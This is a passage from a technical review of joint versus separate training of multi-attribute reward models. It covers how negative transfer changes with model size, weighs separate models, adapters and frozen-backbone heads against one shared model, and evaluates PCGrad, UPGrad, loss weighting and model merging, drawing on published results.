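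The result for summaries may not hold for small models. In models trained on summaries alone, learning changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, so results from the largest models are a poor guide to smaller ones. Mixing can also worsen calibration, which accuracy doesn't measure. Models trained on helpfulness alone were well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

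### Speech recognition: a loss that becomes a gain

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared joint models with single-task models at several sizes. They trained OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English and 125,000 hours of foreign speech with English translations. The models had between 39 million and 1.55 billion parameters. They trained the single-task models only to transcribe English.

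A joint model uses about 65% of its training computation on transcribing English, so an English-only model of the same size would normally get more training on that task. Radford and colleagues therefore compared models trained with the same amount of computation on English. The small joint models made more errors than the English-only models, which is negative transfer. The joint models improved faster with scale, and the largest made fewer errors than the English-only ones. The largest joint models did slightly better even without the adjustment for computation. The paper presents these results as curves, so the exact gaps aren't available.

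The joint models' gain at larger sizes may depend on extra data. They were trained on about 242,000 hours of audio that the English-only models were not, and a large model may be better able to use it. Extra HelpSteer attributes add ratings but no new responses, so the loss from joint training could shrink as reward models grow without ever becoming a gain.

### T5 at two sizes

*Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (Mueller, Andrews and Dredze, 2022) compared joint and single-task training in two sizes of the language model T5, T5-Small (roughly 80 million parameters) and T5-Base (roughly 250 million). The tasks came from GLUE, a benchmark of English understanding in which each task has its own texts. In one design, the tasks shared an encoder but had separate output layers, much like attribute heads. In the other, they also shared a decoder that wrote every answer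 as text.

The table shows how many points joint training added or removed on each test.

| Test | Separate heads, Small | Separate heads, Base | Shared decoder, Small | Shared decoder, Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (acceptable grammar) | −5.9 | −2.4 | −1.2 | +2.1 |
| SST (sentiment) | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| MSRPC (paraphrases) | +1.8 | +3.0 | +2.3 | +4.7 |
| STS-B (similar meaning) | +0.1 | −0.6 | +3.7 | +1.4 |
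| QQP (duplicate questions) | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| MNLI (entailment) | −2.1 | −2.5 | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| MNLI, other text types | −2.3 | −2.4 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | −2.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| RTE (entailment, little data) | +3.7 | +6.0 | +9.1 | +9.5 |
| Average | −0.9 | −0.1 | +1.0 | +1.6 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that joint training lowers T5-Small's average score and raises T5-Base's. However, their single-task averages don't match the individual scores printed beside them. The averages above are calculated from those individual scores and show a smaller change. Between T5-Small and T5-Base, a loss of 0.9 points nearly disappears with separate heads, and a gain of 1.0 points grows to 1.6 with a shared decoder.

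The improvement with separate heads is also uneven across tasks. Most of it comes from a smaller loss on CoLA and larger gains on RTE and MSRPC, the two tasks with the least training data. The losses on MNLI, which has far more data, grew slightly as the model got larger. MNLI may be the better guide to HelpSteer, where every attribute has the same amount of data.

### Wider networks without pretraining

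Besides having more parameters, larger language models tend to have learned better features from pretraining, which could reduce interference on its own. Zhang and colleagues, whose separate measures of interference and transfer were described earlier, avoided this complication by training one type of image classifier from scratch at four widths, with between 29,000 and 1.85 million parameters. Each of their three datasets had 100 categories and the same number of training images.

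At the smallest width, joint training on two datasets lowered accuracy on both. At the largest, it raised accuracy except on CIFAR-100 when both datasets had equal weight in the loss, where accuracy still fell. As width increased, interference generally fell and transfer rose. Models trained on all three datasets took longer to level off, presumably because they had more to learn. A reward model with 19 attributes might likewise need a larger backbone than one with five.

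Part of the fall in interference would happen even without joint training, because wider models are more accurate, and two models that are right more often also agree more often. A single-dataset model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 42.4% at the smallest width to 70.5% at the largest. The net change in accuracy is a safer measure, and it also mostly improved with width.

### Graph networks: a loss that width doesn't remove

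Li, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities*, found a loss at every width they tested. They trained graph networks, which learn from the connections between items, to predict which communities the members of an online network belong to. Each community is a separate yes-or-no task with its own output layer. Because all the tasks concern the same online network, the experiment is more like attribute rating than the speech or GLUE experiments are, although the tasks train on partly different members.

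The researchers took two tasks that interfered with each other and varied the width of the shared network. They measured performance on one task by F1 score.

| Width (units) | Single-task F1 | Joint F1 | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 46.3 | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| 64 | 46.3 | 25.5 | 20.8 |
| 128 | 47.0 | 28.8 | 18.2 |
| 256 | 43.3 | 32.4 | 10.9 |
| 512 | 42.9 | 27.7 | 15.2 |
| 1,024 | 43.3 | 26.5 | 16.8 |
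| 2,048 | 43.6 | 19.7 | 23.9 |

The gap halved between 32 and 256 units, then more than doubled. A researcher who stopped at 256 units would have concluded that increasing model size was solving the problem. The reported variation around each score is at most 0.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Li and colleagues also saw a persistent loss in a second type of graph network.

Lack of capacity can't easily explain these results. A single-task network with 32 units scores 46.3, and a joint network with 64 units has roughly enough room for two such networks side by side. A joint network with 2,048 units has room for 64. The joint network could therefore have matched the single-task score, but training didn't find such a solution. This is the limitation of the capacity theorem noted earlier.

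Li and colleagues blame differences in how information spreads through the graph from different communities. Attribute ratings have no obvious counterpart, since every prediction starts from the same text. Li and colleagues also chose the pair of tasks because it showed negative transfer. The experiment shows that making a model wider can fail to remove a severe loss, but not how often this happens.

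### Which part of size makes the difference?

At least three things can change as a model grows. A wider model has more room for separate features. A larger pretrained model usually starts with better features. If the dataset stays the same size, there is less data per parameter. The five experiments vary these factors as follows.

| Experiment | Width | Pretraining | Data per parameter | Result as models grow |
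|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 13M to 52B | Rises | Improves | Falls | Less sensitive to the mixture |
| Mueller and colleagues, two sizes of T5 | Rises | Improves | Falls | Average result improves slightly |
| Radford and colleagues, 39M to 1.55B | Rises | None | Falls | Loss becomes a gain |
| Zhang and colleagues, 29,000 to 1.85M | Rises | None | Falls | Loss mostly becomes a gain |
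| Li and colleagues, 32 to 2,048 units | Rises | None | Falls | Large loss remains |

The speech and image results show that joint training can improve with size even without better pretraining. The graph result shows that extra width isn't always enough. The effect of pretraining remains unclear, because in both experiments with pretrained models, the wider models were also better pretrained.

Mueller and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of pretraining at a fixed model size. They replaced the pretrained weights of T5-Small's decoders with random ones and trained the joint models again. With a separate decoder for each task, the average score rose from 73.2 to 75.4 on GLUE but fell from 57.4 to 37.5 on a second benchmark, where most tasks require longer answers. Mueller and colleagues didn't retrain the single-task models with random decoder weights, so the effect of pretraining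 on the transfer gap is unknown.

Less data per parameter could also make joint training look better by making single-task models worse. In the linear regressions discussed earlier, the single-task error $V$ increases with the number of features for a fixed number of examples. Suppose there are 300 examples, the noise variance is 0.25, and the expected squared distance between the two tasks' true weights is 0.2. With 50 features, $V$ is 0.05, and sharing helps only if the other dataset is small enough. With 150 features, $V$ is 0.25, and sharing always helps because extra data can reduce the single-task error by more, even though the tasks are no more alike.

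This can't be the main explanation for the image results, because the single-dataset models became more accurate as they got wider. It doesn't explain the graph network results either. Their single-task score fell slightly as width increased, which should have favoured joint training, yet the joint score at 2,048 units was the lowest of all.

Separating the effect of data from that of width requires varying the amount of data at one model size. Radford and colleagues did this with a 769M Whisper model, training it on between 0.5% and 100% of the audio. With more data, the word error rate fell from 30.5% to 9.9% in English and from 92.4% to 29.2% across other languages. But all of these models were trained jointly, so the results don't show whether more data makes the transfer gap larger or smaller.

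Moving from a 0.6B reward model to an 8B one in the same family would provide more width and probably better pretraining, but HelpSteer2 would still have only about 20,000 rated responses, or about one-thirteenth as much data per parameter. The absolute sizes in these experiments are little help in predicting the result. Even a 0.6B reward model is larger than most models that showed negative transfer in speech or image recognition, but it has a different task and far less training data.

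### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

A more recent paper, *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, suggests that larger models can suffer more from interference, though in a different kind of training. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers. Learning to solve some problems made the models less likely to solve others. Average accuracy rose, but the share of problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts usually fell.

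Nguyen and colleagues say this last loss tends to be worse in larger models. Their results for two models in the Qwen2.5-Math family only partly support this. The table shows the change in the share of problems solved within 102 attempts on the two AIME benchmarks and within about 250 attempts on the others.

| Benchmark | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | −8.1 | +2.9 |
| AIME 2025 | −3.8 | −9.0 |
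| Math500 | −0.6 | −3.2 |
| Minerva | −5.6 | −6.3 |
| Average | −4.5 | −3.9 |

The 7B model lost more on three of the four benchmarks, but its average loss was smaller. The figures compare each model before and after training on all the problems. They don't include models trained on one type of problem alone, so they don't measure negative transfer in the sense used here.

The language model also differs from reward models in that it learns from answers it generates itself, so it rarely learns from a correct solution to which it assigns a low probability. On average, a correct solution with a probability of 50% has 250 times as much weight in training as one with a probability of 0.2%. Problems that the model can already solve therefore dominate training, and interference from them can make the other problems even harder.

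A reward model trains on every rating in a fixed set, however poor its predictions are. With the regression loss, larger errors also produce larger gradients, other things being equal, so an attribute that the model predicts badly has more influence on the shared weights. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a problem that the model rarely solves has less influence.

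## Is it better to train a separate model for each attribute?

Giving each attribute its own trainable weights avoids interference. Ratings of other attributes then can neither harm nor improve the model's predictions for that attribute, and the number of weights to train grows with the number of attributes. Several well-known systems use separate reward models, but their main results don't include a joint model with one output per attribute, so they don't show that separation was the better choice. UniEval provides stronger support for separate models because its single-quality models beat the joint model on seven of eight qualities.

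### Four designs

The table runs from the most separate design to the least.

| Design | What the attributes share | What can interfere | What one attribute can gain from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full model per attribute | Starting weights | Nothing | Nothing |
| One LoRA adapter per attribute | A fixed backbone | Nothing | Nothing |
| Separate heads on a frozen backbone | A fixed backbone and its output | Nothing | Nothing |
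| Fully shared model | A trainable backbone | Conflicting gradients, limited capacity, noisy ratings, one stopping point | Useful features and extra evidence |

A LoRA adapter adds the product of an $m\times r$ matrix and an $r\times n$ matrix to an $m\times n$ weight matrix. It has $r(m+n)$ trainable weights, compared with $mn$ in the original matrix. For a square matrix of width 2,048 and a rank $r$ of 8, that means 32,768 weights instead of 4.2 million. A separate adapter for each attribute can therefore change how the backbone processes a response, but only in a limited way. Heads on a frozen backbone can use only the features it already provides, and training them jointly or separately produces the same heads.

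*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) says that methods that first predict attribute scores have achieved top results on RewardBench. But its example is ArmoRM, which has a frozen backbone, so those results provide little evidence about training a backbone on several attributes at once.

### What five attributes cost

The next table compares the memory and computation needed for five attributes. The estimates use 2 bytes per weight, about 2 arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), and 16 bytes per trainable weight during training with Adam. Each adapter has 1.53 million weights, the size Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used with a 1.1B model in *PARM*.

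| Design | Parameters | Memory for scoring | Passes per response | Operations per token | Memory for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five 1B models | 5B | 10 GB | 5 | 10 billion | 16 GB, one at a time |
| One shared 5B model | 5B | 10 GB | 1 | 10 billion | 80 GB |
| One 1B model with five adapters | 1.01B | 2 GB | 5 | 10 billion | 2 GB |
| One shared 1B model | 1B | 2 GB | 1 | 2 billion | 16 GB |

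The memory figures don't include the intermediate results a model stores while it runs. A frozen 1B backbone with five simple heads would need one pass and about 2 GB for either scoring or training.

Adapters save memory but not computation. Each one changes the calculations inside the backbone, so the backbone has to process the response again for every attribute. The five passes can run in parallel. Someone who needs only the verbosity score can skip the other four, whereas a shared 5B model has to run in full even for one score.

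Measured generation times match this count only roughly. Lin and colleagues used 1.1B reward models to guide a 7B language model as it wrote. Generating 512 tokens took 48.4 seconds with three separate adapters and 39.0 seconds with one shared adapter, a ratio of 1.24. The ratio predicted by counting the weights in use, including the language model's, is about 1.3. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger speedup when 7B reward models guide a 13B language model. Generating 128 tokens took 18.6 seconds with three adapters and 8.7 seconds with one, a ratio of 2.1, compared with a predicted ratio of about 1.7.

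### Equal backbone size or equal total size?

The transfer gap compares models with the same backbone size, which isolates the effect of sharing. A developer with a fixed amount of memory instead chooses between, for example, five 1B models and one shared 5B model. A shared model that does worse than separate models at equal backbone size can still do better at equal total memory, because it can use the larger backbone.

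The formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to helpfulness accuracy gives a rough idea of how much that size is worth. If its logarithms are natural, making a model $K$ times larger adds

$$0.007\ln K$$

to its accuracy, or about 1.1 percentage points for $K=5$. Suppose that a single-attribute 1B model scores 70.0% on an attribute and that joint training costs 0.8 points at any size. The shared 1B model then scores 69.2%, so separation wins at equal backbone size. The shared 5B model scores 70.3%, so sharing wins at equal total size. If joint training cost 2 points, the shared 5B model would score only 69.1%, and separation would win both comparisons.

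This formula puts the break-even loss at 0.5 points for two attributes, 1.1 for five and 2.1 for nineteen. UniEval's losses on summaries range from roughly 0.7 to 2.4 points of pairwise accuracy, so some would fall below the five-attribute threshold and others above it. The formula comes from one dataset of helpfulness comparisons, so other attributes may benefit more or less from size. If the loss from joint training also shrinks as models grow, the shared 5B model has a further advantage.

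None of the systems below compares the designs at equal total size.

### Llama 2's helpfulness and safety models

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open chat models, argues directly for separate reward models. Helpfulness and safety sometimes favour different responses, so a single reward model may struggle to do well on both. It would have to choose the better response and also tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones. Meta therefore trained one reward model for each quality. The table shows how often each model agreed with human preferences.

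| Test data | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta helpfulness | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta safety | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 71.0% | 74.7% |

Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models each do best on their own quality, but the helpfulness model is only 1.7 points behind the safety model on Meta's safety data. The paper reports no joint model, so we can't tell whether one would have matched both separate models. The helpfulness and safety preferences also come from separate datasets with different prompts, so a joint model would not have tested training on different attributes of the same responses.

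The two models still shared some training data. The helpfulness model also trained on samples from the safety data and public datasets, and the safety model's training mixture included 10% helpfulness data, which was especially useful for comparing two safe responses. Meta's team also saw no negative transfer from the public datasets, so their experience supports a good deal of mixing.

Separate models made it easy to use different losses. The safety model had an extra loss for predicting whether each response was safe, which raised its accuracy from 63.7% to 64.5% and the share of unsafe responses it caught from 73.0% to 90.4%. But a shared backbone with two heads could also use a different loss for each head.

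### Safe RLHF's reward and cost models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used data closer to HelpSteer's, because annotators ranked the same pairs of responses on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on the harmlessness rankings, then used both to train the 7B language model Alpaca. The training algorithm is designed to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, and it gives the cost more weight when the average exceeds that limit.

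Dai and colleagues chose this approach so that annotators would not have to weigh helpfulness against harm and the algorithm could adjust the balance during training. Agreement between annotators was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. A language model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

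The main experiment in Safe RLHF compares a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmlessness with a single model of overall preference. Quan cites the paper as evidence that training a reward model on both qualities at once makes it worse at each, but this experiment doesn't include a joint model that predicts both. The first reward and cost models ordered 78.1% and 74.5% of their test pairs correctly, but there is no joint result for comparison. The experiment supports separate labels and scores, which one backbone with two heads could also provide.

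### Fine-Grained RLHF's three reward models

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had a more practical reason to use separate models in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, uses three reward models that judge different amounts of text. All three are built on Longformer-base, with about 150 million parameters, and assess answers to questions about given passages.

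The relevance model checks each part of a sentence without the passages as input, and its accuracy was 69.6%. The factuality model checks whole sentences, takes the passages as input, and reached 77.8%. The completeness model was trained on pairs of answers, gives each whole answer one score, and reached 70.9%. A model of overall preference reached only 57.2%, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that overall judgements are more ambiguous. This compares different kinds of label, and the main results include no model trained jointly on all three qualities.

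A joint model would need a common input format, but the labels would be compatible. Annotators marked all three kinds of error in the same answers. They didn't check facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant, so the researchers left the affected sentences out of the factuality loss. A joint model could also leave them out, using the kind of switch that handles missing ratings in the ten-output model.

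In Wu and colleagues' experiments, using three reward models added only about 1% to the language model's training time, although they list the extra computation and memory as a limitation. Their language model, T5-large, has about five times as many parameters as each reward model and has to write every answer token by token. Using separate reward models would add much more computation in a setup like that of Yin and colleagues, whose usual reward model was twice the size of the language model.

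Separate reward models also don't stop the qualities from conflicting when the language model is trained. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model from that training, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens and its completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74, but the share of text judged relevant fell from 52% to 25%. The language model still has to trade relevance against completeness, however accurate the individual reward models are.

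### One adapter for each capability

Quan's DMoERM, the 1.8B system described earlier, uses one LoRA adapter per attribute. For roleplay prompts, Quan first trained the whole backbone on 60% of the human preference data. The backbone's accuracy on overall preference levelled off at 56%.

Quan then trained six rank-32 adapters, one for each capability, such as empathy or richness of content. Ernie Bot, a commercial language model, labelled the data by comparing each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped the second time. Quan kept only the pairs for which both answers agreed. Each adapter ordered 80% to 86% of test pairs correctly on its own capability. In the last stage, a small network combined the adapters' internal representations and learned overall preference from the remaining 40% of the human data. This raised accuracy on overall preference to 68%.

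The adapters' higher accuracies are based on machine-made labels, and filtering out the inconsistent answers removed many close comparisons. The gap therefore doesn't mean that single capabilities are that much easier to learn than overall preference.

The rise from 56% to 68% is more informative, but separation is only one possible cause. The system also learned from capability labels produced by another language model and, in the last stage, from new human preferences. Quan also tested groups of five adapters, all trained on overall preference from different random seeds. DMoERM beat these groups by 6 to 8 points, so having several adapters can't explain the whole gain, but the capability labels may explain part of that lead because the groups were trained without them.

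The missing control is one model trained jointly on all six sets of capability labels, followed by the same combining stage. A shared rank-32 adapter with six heads would match the size of each separate adapter, and a shared rank-192 adapter would match their total size. If either also reached 68%, the benefit would come from the capability labels rather than from keeping the adapters separate. Joint training might also need less compute, since training DMoERM for one category of prompt took about 80 GPU-hours, roughly eight times as many as an ordinary reward model of the same size.

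### Separate heads on a frozen backbone

*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) froze the backbone of its reward model, IntelliReward, and trained only the heads, on a small set of labels. The model judges questions that reviewers might ask about a scientific paper, predicting whether each one requires effort to answer, cites evidence from the paper, and is grounded in the paper's content. Experts labelled all three attributes for 572 question-paper pairs.

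The backbone is gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion parameters, well above the size range of interest here. Each attribute has its own small transformer network as a head. With the backbone frozen, accuracy was 70% on effort, 76% on evidence and 70% on grounding. Training the backbone as well gave 71%, 78% and 70%, which raised the average from 72% to 73%. Even if all 572 pairs had been available for testing, the standard error of a 72% accuracy would be about 1.9 points, so this gain could easily be chance.

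There is no single-attribute control. The frozen version hardly needs one, because its heads share no trainable weights. The trainable version does need one, because adapting the backbone could produce a net gain even if interference between attributes caused some loss.

Freezing the backbone may do little harm here because so few labels are available to train it. When Zhang and colleagues trained 2B models on overall preference, freezing lowered accuracy more with 400,000 preference pairs than with 40,000. The backbones and tasks differ too much to treat these results as one trend, but they suggest that freezing becomes a worse choice as the amount of data grows.

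### The case for sharing

Sharing a model across attributes is most useful when an attribute has few ratings, because a separate model would have to learn everything from those few. In the linear regressions discussed earlier, a task with fewer examples can benefit from less similar tasks.

The strongest experimental evidence for sharing comes from reward models that score each possible next token to guide a frozen language model. Lin and colleagues compared one adapter per attribute with a single adapter, PARM, that takes the user's desired attribute weights as input. Half of PARM's rank is shared by all attributes, and the other half depends on those weights. Other reward models had scored the same responses for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, so this is a case where several attributes are labelled on the same text.

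They measured hypervolume, which is larger when the system achieves a better and wider range of trade-offs between the attributes. With 1.1B reward models, the shared adapter scored 82.1 and the three separate ones scored 44.4, even though the separate adapters had three times as many trainable weights in total. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern with 7B reward models, with 119.2 for PARM and 97.4 for separate adapters. Their own model, UniARM, replaces PARM's attribute-dependent half with adjustments to the shared features and scored 125.6.

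These experiments evaluate the text that a language model produces under guidance, not per-attribute accuracy. Lin and colleagues argue that separately trained adapters conflict when the system adds their scores. If so, separate training could make each adapter more accurate on its own attribute and still make the combined score worse. Scores may combine better if they are learned from the same representation and training accounts for how they will be combined.

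The size of the advantage also depends on the setup. Both teams ran a safety test with the same 7B model and dataset, and measured how closely the output followed the user's weights. The separate adapters scored 0.80 in Lin and colleagues' test and 1.78 in Xie and colleagues', while PARM scored 2.59 and 2.75. In Lin and colleagues' earlier test, PARM also trained for two passes over the data and the separate adapters for one. PARM scored higher in both tests, but the separate adapters' score changed so much between them that the size of PARM's lead is uncertain.

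### When each design is reasonable

Separate full models make sense when the attributes need different inputs or apply to different amounts of text, as in Fine-Grained RLHF. They are also reasonable when the labels come from different kinds of prompt and mistakes on one attribute are especially serious, as with safety. In either case, each attribute should have enough labels of its own, and the developer must have enough compute for the extra passes.

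Adapters suit a developer who is short of memory but can wait for several passes. They also let the developer add or retrain one attribute without changing the others. A frozen backbone with separate heads is a sensible choice when there are only a few hundred labels, or when dozens of attributes must be scored in one pass, if the backbone already represents the relevant qualities well.

A fully shared model is a reasonable starting point for HelpSteer2, where every response has all five ratings and one pass can predict them all. The evidence that sharing would cause negative transfer here is still indirect. A developer who cares most about verbosity or complexity could train one single-attribute model of the same size as a check, and keep it only if it is clearly more accurate than the shared model on held-out ratings.

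## Can a different way of joint training avoid the loss?

A developer has alternatives to following the gradient of the summed loss, such as removing the conflicting parts of the attributes' gradients, weighting the losses differently, or training one model per attribute and merging the models into a single backbone. Each can help in some circumstances. But most of the tests involve translation, image recognition or models that write out their evaluations, so they are only indirect evidence about training on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

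### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

PCGrad, the projection method that Yu and colleagues proposed, changes gradients only where they conflict. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute each attribute's gradient on the shared weights separately.
2. Take one attribute's gradient $g_i$ and compare it with the other attributes' original gradients in random order.
3. Whenever the inner product with another gradient $g_j$ is negative, subtract the part of $g_i$ that points against $g_j$:

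$$g_i\leftarrow g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j .$$

4. Do the same for every attribute, add up the results, and pass the sum to an optimiser such as Adam.

The earlier gradients $g_1=(3,1)$ and $g_2=(-1,0.5)$ have an inner product of −2.5. Projecting each gradient to be perpendicular to the other changes the first to $(3,1)+2(-1,0.5)=(1,2)$ and the second to $(-1,0.5)+0.25(3,1)=(-0.25,0.75)$. The projected gradients sum to $(0.75,2.75)$. To first order, a step of size 0.01 against this sum lowers the first loss by 0.05 and the second by 0.00625, whereas the ordinary joint step raised the second loss by 0.0125.

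When two gradients conflict at an angle $\varphi$, PCGrad lowers each loss by $\sin^2\varphi$ times as much as a step on that loss alone would. Here the angle is 135°, so each attribute makes half the progress it would make alone. The total loss falls by 0.056, slightly less than the 0.0625 from an ordinary step. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, projection removes both entirely and training stops, even when an ordinary step would still lower the total loss, as with gradients of $(2,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Yu and colleagues argue that this is unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy.

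The guarantee that neither loss rises also holds only if the step is small. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 10 along the step, as in the earlier example, the first loss falls by only about 0.09 and the second rises by about 0.34. The total loss is higher than after the ordinary step because PCGrad's step is longer. Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad reaches a lower total loss after one step under certain conditions, which include strong conflict, high curvature and a large enough step. But their curvature condition can hold only if PCGrad's step is shorter than the ordinary one. Here the squared length of PCGrad's step is 1.3 times that of the ordinary step, so the theorem doesn't apply.

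### Three or more attributes

HelpSteer has five attributes, and with more than two, PCGrad can raise a loss even when the step is tiny. Removing one conflict can bring back another that the method has already removed. Suppose that three attributes have the gradients

$$g_1=(-2,-4,4),\qquad g_2=(1,0,0),\qquad g_3=(-1,1,0).$$

Every pair of gradients conflicts. Projecting $g_1$ against $g_2$ gives $(0,-4,4)$, which still conflicts with $g_3$. Projecting that against $g_3$ gives $(-2,-2,4)$, which conflicts with $g_2$. Projecting $g_1$ against $g_3$ first and then $g_2$ gives $(0,-3,4)$, which conflicts with $g_3$. The other two gradients are too short to offset these conflicts, so PCGrad's final step raises either the second or the third loss, whichever order it uses. However, a step in the direction $-(1,2,3)$ would lower all three losses.

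Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, fix this problem by considering all the gradients at once. Their method, UPGrad, replaces each gradient with the nearest vector that doesn't conflict with any of the gradients, then averages the results. In the example, it turns $g_1$ into $(0,0,4)$. The average can't conflict with any attribute's gradient, so a small enough step raises none of the losses. They prove that, for smooth convex losses and under some further conditions, UPGrad converges to a point where no loss can improve without another getting worse.

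Such a point may still be worse for verbosity than a model trained on verbosity alone. UPGrad's guarantee is relative to each loss's value one step earlier, whereas the transfer gap is the difference between the finished model and a single-attribute model. The guarantee also covers only the responses in the current batch. Changing how gradients are combined also cannot add capacity to the backbone.

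### Does projection beat an ordinary weighted sum?

PCGrad's step in the first example can also be written as

$$(0.75,2.75)=1.25\,g_1+3\,g_2 .$$

Here, the PCGrad step is an ordinary joint step in which the second attribute has 2.4 times the weight of the first. PCGrad recalculates these weights at every step and gives more weight to the attribute with the shorter gradient. If the weights barely change during training, a developer could use fixed weights and get much the same model.

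Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into French and a second language. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% to find the best available trade-offs between the two languages. PCGrad and similar methods matched these trade-offs but never improved on them, and in most runs the effective weights they gave the two languages hardly changed.

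With Romanian as the second language, a fixed 30–70 split gave the best test results in both languages. The specialised methods stayed near equal weights and did significantly worse. Romanian had about 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French, and the cause here was overfitting on the smaller dataset, which removing gradient conflicts doesn't address.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, reached a similar conclusion without tuning the weights. They weighted every task equally and limited overfitting with standard techniques such as early stopping and dropout. None of the specialised methods consistently did better in image recognition or reinforcement learning. One of their datasets was CelebA, the labelled photographs mentioned earlier as a close parallel to attribute ratings. They suggest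 that the specialised methods work partly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less compute can also do.

Yu and colleagues had reported large gains, including more than 30 percentage points in reinforcement learning. Weak baselines may explain part of the disagreement. Kurin and colleagues point out that several earlier papers, including the PCGrad paper, reported results on validation data, which makes overfitting easier. When Xin and colleagues searched only three widely spaced learning rates, results varied six to seven times as much as when they changed the random seed. A comparison between joint and single-attribute reward models would face the same problem.

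PCGrad also takes more memory and time because it needs a separate gradient for each attribute. With a 7B backbone and 2 bytes per number, five gradients take 70 GB. In the translation experiments, computing separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues gained more from the same training time by quadrupling the number of layers, which improved both languages.

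These studies don't cover reward models, so PCGrad could still help there. But a test would have to compare it with a well-tuned weighted sum as well as with equal weights.

### What loss weights can and cannot repair

A weighted joint loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\mathcal{L}_k ,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the weight on attribute $k$. Raising an attribute's weight makes its gradient longer relative to the others. In the two-attribute example, a small step lowers both losses if the second attribute has between two and four times the weight of the first.

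Weighting the losses is therefore a sensible remedy when an attribute has too little influence on training. Verbosity in the ten-output Mistral-7B model is a good candidate because its ratings are relatively scarce. Coherence in HelpSteer2 is a harder case because its ratings vary little and are also noisy. Dividing each loss by the variance of its ratings would make up for the low variance, but the larger weight would also give the noise more influence over the backbone.

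If the backbone lacks capacity, adjusting the attribute weights only changes which attributes the model captures poorly. In the earlier linear model with one shared dimension, tripling the weight on verbosity raises the captured share of its variance from 2% to 99%, but lowers the shares for helpfulness and correctness from 97% to 3%.

Finding good weights can also take more training than the problem justifies. With an optimiser like Adam, only the ratios between the weights matter much, so five attributes have four ratios to tune. Trying three values for each ratio takes 81 training runs, compared with five to train a separate model for every attribute. A smaller search might be enough, since SMORM's two kinds of head both improved with weights that differed by a factor of ten.

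### Merging rating formats in Prometheus 2

Weight merging avoids conflict during training altogether. The developer trains separate models from the same starting point and then combines their weights, for example by averaging them:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B .$$

The merged model is the same size as either original and needs only one pass to score a response.

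Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, compared model merging with joint and separate training for evaluators that write feedback before giving a verdict. Their two training datasets differ in rating format, not in attribute. One trains the model to score a single response from 1 to 5 (direct assessment), and the other trains it to choose the better of two (pairwise ranking). Both datasets cover the same 1,000 criteria, so even the models trained on one format learned many criteria jointly.

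The table shows correlation with GPT-4's scores for direct assessment, and percentage agreement with human choices for pairwise ranking. The "separate" rows use the model trained on the format being tested.

| Backbone and training | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK | Direct average | HHH | MT Bench (human) | Auto-J | Pairwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, separate | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.519 | 0.539 | 78.7 | 67.1 | 72.0 | 72.6 |
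| Mistral 7B, joint | 0.548 | 0.450 | 0.457 | 0.485 | 80.1 | 65.5 | 73.6 | 73.1 |
| Mistral 7B, merged | 0.666 | 0.548 | 0.659 | 0.624 | 74.7 | 70.8 | 75.1 | 73.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, separate | 0.625 | 0.664 | 0.587 | 0.625 | 84.2 | 66.3 | 75.7 | 75.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, joint | 0.628 | 0.560 | 0.596 | 0.595 | 82.4 | 68.7 | 74.8 | 75.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, merged | 0.685 | 0.665 | 0.659 | 0.670 | 85.5 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 79.2 |

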